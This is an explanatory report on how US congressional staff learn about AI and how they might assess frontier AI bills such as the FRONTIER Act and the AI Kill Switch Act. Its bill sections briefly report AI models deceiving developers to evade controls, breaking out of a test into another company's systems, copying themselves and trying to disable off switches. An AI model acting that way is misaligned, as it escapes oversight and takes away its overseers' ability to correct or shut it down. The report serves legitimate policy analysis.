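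- The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, sent six AI fellows to the Senate in 2023. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists their hosts as the Banking Committee and Senators Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds. Their previous employers included universities, federal agencies, Microsoft, Meta and Google.
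- FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. FAI also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Besides the usual research, drafting and memos, a fellow can read a technical paper and tell the legislative director whether a lobbyist has described it fairly. Aides can also ask a fellow basic questions they would be embarrassed to ask in a meeting with Google.

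Horizon fellowships are temporary, but fellows often stay in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that 100% of fellows remained in policy or public service afterward. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to present the program favorably, but Horizon's critics also report that many fellows get job offers from their hosts.

### The dispute over who funds them

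In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, who were Chuck Schumer's main partners on AI legislation, each had such a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

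The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's published grants include $2,869,940 for the 2022 group of technology policy fellows.

Critics said the fellows would steer Congress toward long-term dangers and away from rules on present harms. Critics also said the fellows gave AI companies a foothold in the offices that would regulate them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* notes that Open Philanthropy, Horizon's first funder, was also an early backer of OpenAI. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a grantmaker that fears frontier AI would presumably want stricter rules for OpenAI than the company wants for itself. Critics can reply that strict rules such as licensing would protect large companies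 from smaller rivals.

The complaint about industry applies more directly to the AAAS program. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* described reports in December 2023 that five AI companies, including Microsoft and Google, were supporting the program that placed the six Senate fellows. Those companies had a financial interest in the rules the fellows' hosts were considering.

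The argument about Horizon resumed in late 2025, this time over chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do good as efficiently as possible. Many people in the movement fear an AI catastrophe. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow helped shape the bill. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called Horizon's program a conflict of interest.

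Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the fellows' work entirely to their hosts. The newspaper counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also noted that some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

That is decent evidence against the idea that Horizon sends out a disciplined team of lobbyists, but fellows could still have a subtler influence. When a fellow is the only person in the office who can follow a technical argument, the fellow largely decides which papers the office reads and which experts it calls, even if the member decides everything else. But offices choose their fellows. A senator who already wants to restrict chip sales to China will pick someone who knows about chips, and the resulting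 bill then looks like the fellow's doing.

Outsiders cannot fully identify Horizon's donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million. Almost 60% of the total came through donor-advised funds such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from clients not named in the filings. Horizon refuses corporate funding, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs, but an individual with AI investments could still give through such a fund.

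Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good but asks why Congress relies on them instead of hiring its own technical staff. An office that gave up its fellow now would probably get its technical explanations from lobbyists.

### Think tanks and newsletters

Think tanks fill some of the same gap and, unlike CRS, will tell an aide how to vote. But an aide who wants a second opinion has reason to check who funds it. Horizon has placed fellows at the RAND Corporation and the Heritage Foundation, so a think tank expert may be paid by the same donors as the fellow in the aide's own office.

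Most aides keep up with AI from day to day through the news, some of which comes from inside Congress. A staff member of the Senate Republican Policy Committee, who covers AI among other subjects, publishes weekly updates for Senate staff, according to a biography in Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An update from a party's own policy staff saves an aide from working out where colleagues stand. But news is a poor guide to a danger that hasn't happened yet, because reporters need an event to write about, such as a hearing, a lawsuit or an accident.

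### Seminars and trips

Outside groups also pay for aides to travel outside Washington to learn about AI. LegiStorm's *Privately financed travel increasingly focused on AI* (2024), based on disclosure forms, counted 24 trips with AI as a stated purpose in 2022, about 80 in 2023, and 89 in roughly the first half of 2024. Sponsors spent nearly $500,000 on such travel in that part of 2024.

Universities run many of the courses. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes a Johns Hopkins session for about 50 aides and similar ones at Princeton. In spring 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a three-day seminar for senior staff, which it co-sponsored with the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The House Committee on Ethics (2026) must approve such trips in advance, and it cleared one Science Committee aide for the MIT trip the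 day before departure. Aides must disclose the trip within 15 days of returning.

Industry groups organize trips under the same rules. Moore (2026), in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, investigated the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that a Democratic fundraising firm set up in December 2024. The nonprofit has taken senior aides on visits to Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Anduril, and has put them up at places such as a five-star London hotel. Twelve of its 15 advisers are current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies.

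*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, part of a technology trade association, took a dozen aides to Austin in May 2026 to meet executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after the aides returned, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act.

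The trip's timing proves little, although it looks bad. A 269-page bill takes more than four days to write, and this one would require large developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. The trip matters more for its possible effect on amendments, since some of the same aides will advise on them. They spent three days with companies that want Congress to override state laws, and there is no sign that they spent as long with anyone who opposes that.

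### Stanford's boot camp

The best-documented course is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs each August. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) puts attendance at 24 in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, with the parties about evenly represented. The August 2026 program includes biographies of 24 participants.

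*Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, Best of AI's summary of a news article about an earlier session, names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the session's main funder. Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, said his division took no corporate money. The participants' travel disclosures should show who paid in 2026.

The program had 15 numbered daytime sessions over three days, besides visits to a robotics center and a national laboratory.

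| Day | Subjects of the daytime sessions |
|---|---|
| Monday | Human-centered AI; data; computing power and chips; safe and robust AI; governance |
| Tuesday | Health care; robotics; education; AI in government; the role of business |
| Wednesday | Scientific discovery; energy; national security; updating the law; AI agents |

Two of the 15 sessions were directly about safety or governance, both on Monday afternoon. Wednesday's session on updating the law could arguably count as a third. Judging by its description, the safety session had little to do with frontier AI and focused on driverless vehicles, autonomous aircraft, biased inputs and systems whose decisions are hard to explain. The governance session was more relevant to frontier AI, with a discussion of laws on model development and government institutes that evaluate AI.

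No session description covers loss of control. The closest is the description of the session on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It lists "delegation of control" among the concerns, after examples such as making travel arrangements and ordering prescription refills. An aide could read that as a concern about mistakes in everyday tasks, such as booking the wrong flight.

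Speakers may have discussed more than the program listed. Rob Reich, on the governance panel, had advised the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Yejin Choi, on the national security panel, lists AI safety among her research interests. Emma Brunskill, who spoke about education, runs a lab that is part of AI Safety @Stanford. Aides could also ask about any topic.

The evening events had the most prominent guests:

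- On Monday, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about automation and the future of work.
- On Tuesday, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice discussed American leadership in innovation.
- On Wednesday, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, talked about where AI is heading.

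Four of these six speakers help run a company with a stake in AI: Huang leads Nvidia, Li leads the startup World Labs, Hennessy chairs the board of Google's parent company, and Rice sits on the board of C3.ai. Tuesday's business panel included speakers from two investment firms and Google DeepMind. The governance panel included Deborah Raji, an expert on AI accountability who was working with a civil rights coalition, but the program lists nobody from an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risk.

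It was reasonable for Stanford not to run a course on catastrophic AI risk, since the participants included a health aide, an energy adviser and a Senate appropriations clerk, and most AI bills concern the ordinary subjects on the schedule. But some participants had real influence over frontier AI bills, including the aide who handles AI for Obernolte and works on preemption and model regulation. Only one of the 24 biographies, that of Senator Josh Hawley's policy counsel, mentions an interest in AI alignment and control. The other aides could have left with a good grounding in AI but no clear account of why some researchers fear losing control of it.

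### Chatbots

Aides who are short on time before a meeting probably ask a chatbot. In the Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their views, up from 17% in 2025. According to Axios, the shares for experts and web searches are about the same. Six in ten use AI at least daily. The most common uses are background research on policies and issues (42%) and writing or editing (40%).

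The sample covers the administration and federal agencies as well as Congress, so the figure for congressional aides alone could be higher or lower. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%), and 13% of Democrats avoided AI at work entirely, compared with 5% of Republicans.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation from August 2026, describes how congressional staff use AI at work. Both chambers let staff use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and staff use about half of them. House guidance forbids entering constituents' information or using AI to finalize legislation, but most staff interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody could recall anyone being punished for breaking them. An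 aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defense bill.

Chatbots are fast and cheap, but they sometimes invent bills that don't exist. CRS tested six AI models on summarizing legislation, and Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that none succeeded. She advised members to come to CRS first, though as its director she has an interest in recommending it. The models are improving quickly, so these results may not hold for later ones. Aides still have to know enough to spot mistakes, which is hardest for those who most need a technical bill summarized.

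An aide who asks ChatGPT or Claude to assess an AI audit bill is using the product of a company that the bill would regulate. Nobody seems to have tested whether chatbots describe AI bills in ways that favor their makers. Some offices limit the risk by restricting what AI can write. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff can use AI to streamline their work but not to produce final speeches or public remarks, and her office does spot checks.

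### How the source shows in the questions

The questions an office asks about a bill may show where its staff have been learning. The clearest documented case involves chatbots. A Republican aide told the Post that his subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the members' questions. If several offices give similar prompts to the same chatbot, their hearings may be very similar.

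No study has traced other sources in this way, so what follows is informed guesswork. An aide just back from a company tour is likely to ask how a developer could comply with fifty sets of state rules. An office with a technical fellow might ask what an auditor would measure, and whether a model could behave differently during a test. An aide who relies on the Congressional Research Service will want to know which agency already has the authority. An aide who has spent three days at Stanford could just as easily ask about hospitals or electricity.

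These are all sensible questions, but asking only one kind is a problem because an aide who has heard only about compliance costs won't think to ask what happens if an audit fails. Hammond points out that Nvidia has many chip experts and also makes its money selling chips. An aide can ask the Congressional Research Service about a company's claim confidentially and for free, but must first suspect that the claim leaves something out.

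## What staff check in the text of an AI bill

No published guide seems to tell congressional staff how to read an AI bill, so the checks below are inferred from how recent bills work and from what sponsors, lawyers and critics have argued about. An aide could probably complete the first three in an evening.

| Check | What it is for | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Finding out which companies have duties, now and in a few years | A technical fellow, the Congressional Research Service |
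| Duties | Seeing whether a company could comply and whether an outsider could tell | A technical fellow, federal AI testers |
| Enforcement | Making sure an agency has the power, staff and money | Committee counsel |
| Penalties and liability | Judging whether fines would matter, and who could sue | Committee counsel, the Congressional Research Service |
| State law | Listing the state laws that would fall | The Congressional Research Service, the state's attorney general |
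| Small developers and open models | Catching burdens on firms the sponsor meant to spare | Local companies, a technical fellow |
| Constitution | Spotting lawsuits that could block the law | Legislative Counsel, the Congressional Research Service |
| Cost | Estimating federal spending and costs to companies and states | The Congressional Budget Office |
| Committees | Learning who can advance the bill or stall it | Committee counsel, the parliamentarian's office |

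Each chamber has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. They work in confidence and take no side on policy, so they can fix a vague definition but won't tell an aide whether the rule is wise. Committee counsel, the lawyers on a committee's staff, can give that advice, but they work for the chair or the ranking member. Outside groups also supply text. For example, the Center for AI Policy published a model bill in April 2024, which the blogger Zvi discussed in *RTFB*.

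### Four bills and where they stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its four titles cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists twelve earlier bills whose text the draft reuses. The sponsors do not appear to have introduced the whole draft since.

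On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It differs from the June draft on thresholds, audits, funding, emergency powers and state law, so an aide working from a June summary would get several answers wrong. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that, as of September 17, none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

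Two bills of other types are useful for comparison. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also on July 23. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Neither bill seems to have advanced since. All three introduced bills will lapse in January unless they become law first.

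### Who the bill covers

Both versions of the Obernolte-Trahan text define a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The model must also be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

The bill uses an older compute threshold. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) traces it to President Biden's executive order on AI and reports that California legislators took it from there for their own safety bill. No publicly disclosed model had reached the threshold in July 2024, according to the law firm Orrick (2024), but models from the leading laboratories have since passed it.

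An aide can test the threshold with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about an eighth of the threshold.

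Money then sorts the developers into tiers. The June draft covered frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and put the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million. The FRONTIER Act has three tiers and counts revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.
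- A large frontier developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

The two versions give these results for some typical developers. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download and run.

| Developer | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
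|---|---|---|
| A leading laboratory, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Every duty | Every duty |
| A start-up selling an app built on a leading laboratory's model | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| An open-weight developer whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| An open-weight developer above the threshold, with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years | Every duty | Middle tier |
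| A laboratory above the threshold with $10 billion from investors and nothing to sell | No frontier duties | Lowest tier |

The last row is strange because revenue is a reasonable sign that a company can afford a compliance department but a poor sign of how dangerous its models are. A rich lab that kept its best model for internal use would not face the audits under either version.

Thresholds like this go out of date in two ways. Computing power gets cheaper, so ordinary models eventually exceed the threshold. Training methods also improve, so developers can build a dangerous model while staying below it. The FRONTIER Act handles the first problem by letting the Commerce Department raise the thresholds. It gives nobody the power to lower them, so Congress would have to pass another law to do that.

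An aide should also look for drafting errors. The posted text of the FRONTIER Act prints the computing threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, fewer than any foundation model takes to train. A court would probably read the number as 10²⁶, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives that figure. Several sections also refer to definitions by letter, although the definitions are numbered. Legislative Counsel can fix both problems in minutes once someone reports them.

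Even without a misprint, loose terms can make a bill cover ordinary software. The FRONTIER Act takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set. The bill counts all spending on AI under this definition toward its tiers, whereas a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball counts only spending mainly attributable to frontier AI. The broad definition does little harm here, because a company must first have a frontier model. In a bill without a computing threshold, it could subject banks and hospitals to rules meant for developers like OpenAI.

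McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the frontier rules would mostly not apply to companies that only use AI. This is right, but the June draft also has a section on layoffs. If AI is a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, the employer would have to disclose that in the notice it must already give its workers. This section could matter more than the frontier rules to an aide whose member represents a large insurer.

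### What developers would have to do

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the June draft's main duties. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they measure and limit catastrophic risk. Developers would have to publish a report on a new model's uses, restrictions and risk assessments before or when they release it. They would have to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. The FRONTIER Act cuts the 15-day deadline to 72 hours and adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

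The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, so harm that builds up over many small incidents doesn't count. The model must also contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

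For each duty, an aide can ask how an outsider would know that a company had broken it. An outsider can easily check whether a company met a deadline or published a framework, but not necessarily whether the framework is any good. California already requires a published framework, and Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a document that describes its practices only in general terms. Bullock works at the Institute for Law & AI and writes from the safety side of the debate. The Obernolte-Trahan text would improve on California's law by letting the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

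The audits are harder to judge. The June draft would make large developers hire a federally licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. A competent auditor can establish this from records and interviews. Very large developers also need a licensed organization to assess whether the framework is good enough.

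That second judgment depends on whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has an accepted method for weighing faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. The definition would also let an auditor accept a larger chance of disaster from a more useful model, which some members might find hard to defend at a town hall.

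The argument for leaving so much to auditors is that Congress would do worse by writing technical standards itself. King, of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* for licensing organizations that can change their methods as models change. The argument seems right, because a test that Congress had put into law in 2024 would probably be useless by now. But relying on auditors makes their independence very important.

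Bullock warned that the June draft might let a developer hire an auditor, hand over the records, and then ignore the findings. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this, and the FRONTIER Act partly does. A very large developer has 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about an assessment, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. However, the bill does not plainly require a developer to carry out an auditor's recommendations when the danger is serious but not imminent.

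Bullock also wanted protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken. The June draft protected only those who report violations, and the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section.

### Who enforces it, and with what money

Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Commerce Department's AI testing group) would license the auditors and receive the reports. The draft authorized $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, allowed it to charge fees, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal pay scale allows.

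An authorization permits spending, but the appropriations committees have to provide the money in a separate bill, and they often provide less than the authorized amount. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who supports both versions, said he was already seeking extra money for the center through appropriations (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

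Under the FRONTIER Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, and would then license auditors, review incident reports and keep a register of developers. The bill authorizes no money for these duties. It lets the Under Secretary collect fees, but only enough to cover the cost of the register. An aide who likes the bill might offer an amendment restoring the June funding, which would be more useful than another cosponsorship.

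Another weakness is that the licensed assessments have no fixed start date. They become mandatory a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first auditor with room for a client, and the bill sets no deadline for granting that license. The June draft counted from enactment instead. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and a department that disliked the program could delay the first license.

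Even so, Bullock considers federal enforcement much stronger than what the states can do. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Since developers choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects the auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal license that the government can revoke gives auditors a reason to be strict.

### Penalties and liability

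To judge a maximum fine, an aide needs to compare it with a company's revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, most violations by developers carry fines of up to $1 million a day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That would be about 22% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which takes in about $1.7 billion a year, and 0.7% for a company that takes in $50 billion.

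The Attorney General could sue to collect, and so could state attorneys general who opt in to receive the reports. States would therefore be able to help with enforcement even where they lose the power to write rules.

Fines go to the government, so the aide also has to check whether injured people could sue. Neither version creates a new right to sue developers. The June draft expressly preserves common law remedies, so a victim could still bring a negligence case in state court.

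Auditors get much more protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that resulted from willful misconduct. This is probably because no small firm could insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But the protection also removes one incentive for auditors to be careful, and the threat of losing their license has to make up for it.

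### What happens to state law

Preemption drew the most criticism in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. For three years, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. Development meant everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and safety testing.

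How far the preemption reaches depends on how judges read "specifically regulating", a phrase Bullock could not find in any existing preemption law. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same reasoning, courts would strike down a state rule for chatbots if a company could obey it only by changing how it trains the model.

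On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have overridden parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It would also have blocked any new laws the states wanted to pass through 2029. Bullock worried more about this than about the loss of existing laws. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had defended it at its release, arguing that states could still protect children and that fifty different laws would hold American companies back against China.

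The sponsors then rewrote the clause. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules only on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. It explicitly exempts laws that protect minors. This is close to the trade Bullock had called reasonable, in which states give up their catastrophic-risk laws in exchange for a federal version.

Three details still need attention. The June preemption would have ended after three years, along with the federal audit and transparency rules, but the new clause has no end date. It also bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations", but the bill doesn't define "new". According to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois, yet a lawyer for one of those states could argue that its existing law isn't new. Finally, the federal bill doesn't require audits of developers in the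 lowest tier, and the states couldn't require them either.

### Small developers and open models

Some in the industry opposed the June draft, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that House Republicans feared the draft would hinder innovation. The sponsors respond that the rules spare small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Franklin said that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, not start-ups.

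This is true of the audits, but the lowest tier has no minimum for revenue or spending. The bill also counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Suppose a start-up with ten employees downloads an open-weight frontier model and fine-tunes it to summarize medical notes. On one reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model. It would have to publish a report before release and report any serious problem within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. On another reading, the original run counts only if the same company did it. The June draft's $50 million minimum would have exempted the start-up on either reading.

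Open-weight developers above the threshold face mostly the same rules as other developers. The bill doesn't forbid them to release a model's parameters, and its security rules apply only to "nonpublic" ones. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against an open model, including modified versions. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded the model could keep running it.

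### Constitutional exposure

Few aides are constitutional lawyers, and their job is mainly to identify the sections that a constitutional lawyer should review. No court has considered any of these bills, so the following points are inferences from the text.

Publication duties could lead to a First Amendment challenge, because they compel companies to speak about their own products. The FRONTIER Act allows redactions for trade secrets and security, which addresses some objections to publication but not the First Amendment one. The phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" appears throughout the bill, presumably to tie each duty to Congress's power over commerce.

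Section 8, on emergency orders, is the most open to challenge. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and can take effect before the company gets a hearing. Courts can't review it until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can bring ten years in prison.

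The company can, however, apply for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. A decision is due within 30 days. A final order needs written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on new facts.

The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is the weak point. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", but a risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. A company's lawyers would argue that "imminent" does not narrow the definition at all. An aide could ask Legislative Counsel to define "imminent" by how soon the harm is likely to occur.

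### The cost estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, normally estimates a bill's cost after a full committee has approved it. An office deciding whether to cosponsor a bill before then has to make its own rough estimate. In the June draft, the AI center alone would cost $300 million over three years, not counting the grants, scholarships and surveys in the other titles.

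CBO also identifies any mandates a bill imposes on companies or on state and local governments. The audits would count as a mandate on developers, and preemption counts as one on the states even when it costs them little. CBO does not put a value on a catastrophe that a law might prevent. The estimate for a bill to reduce frontier AI risk will therefore show costs and hardly any benefits, and an aide may need to explain this to a member who reads only the total.

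### Which committees would get it

The June draft covered so many subjects that at least five House committees could probably have claimed jurisdiction over part of it. Its fraud penalties fall under Judiciary, its layoff notices under Education and Workforce, and its rules on sharing cybersecurity information under Homeland Security. Other sections fall under Energy and Commerce or Science. The FRONTIER Act went only to those last two. Because the sponsors split the draft, several fewer chairs could stall the bill.

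Four of the bill's six original supporters sit on Energy and Commerce and can therefore vote at the markup. DLA Piper names Obernolte and Trahan, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* adds Houchin and Scott Peters, a California Democrat.

### How the answers change for other bills

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would also let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would set up a federal testing program and require developers to take part.

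| Check | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of the most powerful AI systems | Systems above a threshold for training |
| Main duty | Keep a working way to shut the system down | Join federal tests and hand over materials on request |
| Agency | Homeland Security | Energy |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind two incidents that summer. In one, OpenAI models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. In the other, the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw a model. The sponsors want a clear legal process for such cases.

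If a bill requires companies to be able to shut down their models, an inspector can ask for a demonstration, but shutting down a cooperative model is weak evidence that the switch would work on one that resists. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere and to disable their off switches. Businesses that depend on a model would also lose it with little warning, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises. Developers can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, so unless the bill exempts those copies, the requirement could amount to a ban on releasing the most powerful open models.

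The two House bills from July 23 would also conflict, and an office could easily cosponsor both without noticing. A section of the FRONTIER Act makes the Act's own emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That section applies despite any other law that doesn't expressly mention it. If Congress passed both bills, the shutdown power that the other bill gives Homeland Security might not work in the cases its sponsors had in mind.

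The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is shorter and stricter. According to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, model parameters and training data on request, and could not deploy a covered system without complying. Developers forced to hand over so many trade secrets could claim that the government had taken their property without paying for it. The fine is at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, so a judge could not set a lower one for a small mistake.

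The department would have 90 days to start the program and, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out, no new money for it. *Review* also notes that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers, but argues that mandatory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice. An aide whose member opposes licensing should probably treat this bill as a step toward it.

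Parts of the bill reappear in a much longer draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn, which has a title with an "obligation to participate" and an evaluation program with the same name as the bill's. An aide who has read the original can ask Legislative Counsel for a comparison of the two texts and focus on the differences.

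## How staff weigh what AI companies say

An aide who finds a doubtful clause in an AI bill will want to ask someone how it would work in practice. The people who know most about that tend to work for the companies the bill would regulate, so staff have to listen to them but treat what they say with skepticism.

### What companies can offer

Only a developer knows what its unreleased models can do. It can describe a new model to an aide before anyone outside the company can try it, and it can bring the engineer who ran the tests. A professor or a Congressional Research Service analyst can explain how such models work in general but usually can't say anything about a particular one until its release.

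Company lawyers can also send staff an amendment that is ready to file. This is very attractive to an aide who covers eight other subjects, but the text will favor the company. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, accuses Meta in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) of trying to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry total immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. An aide reading a paragraph like that the night before a markup could easily miss how broad its effect would be.

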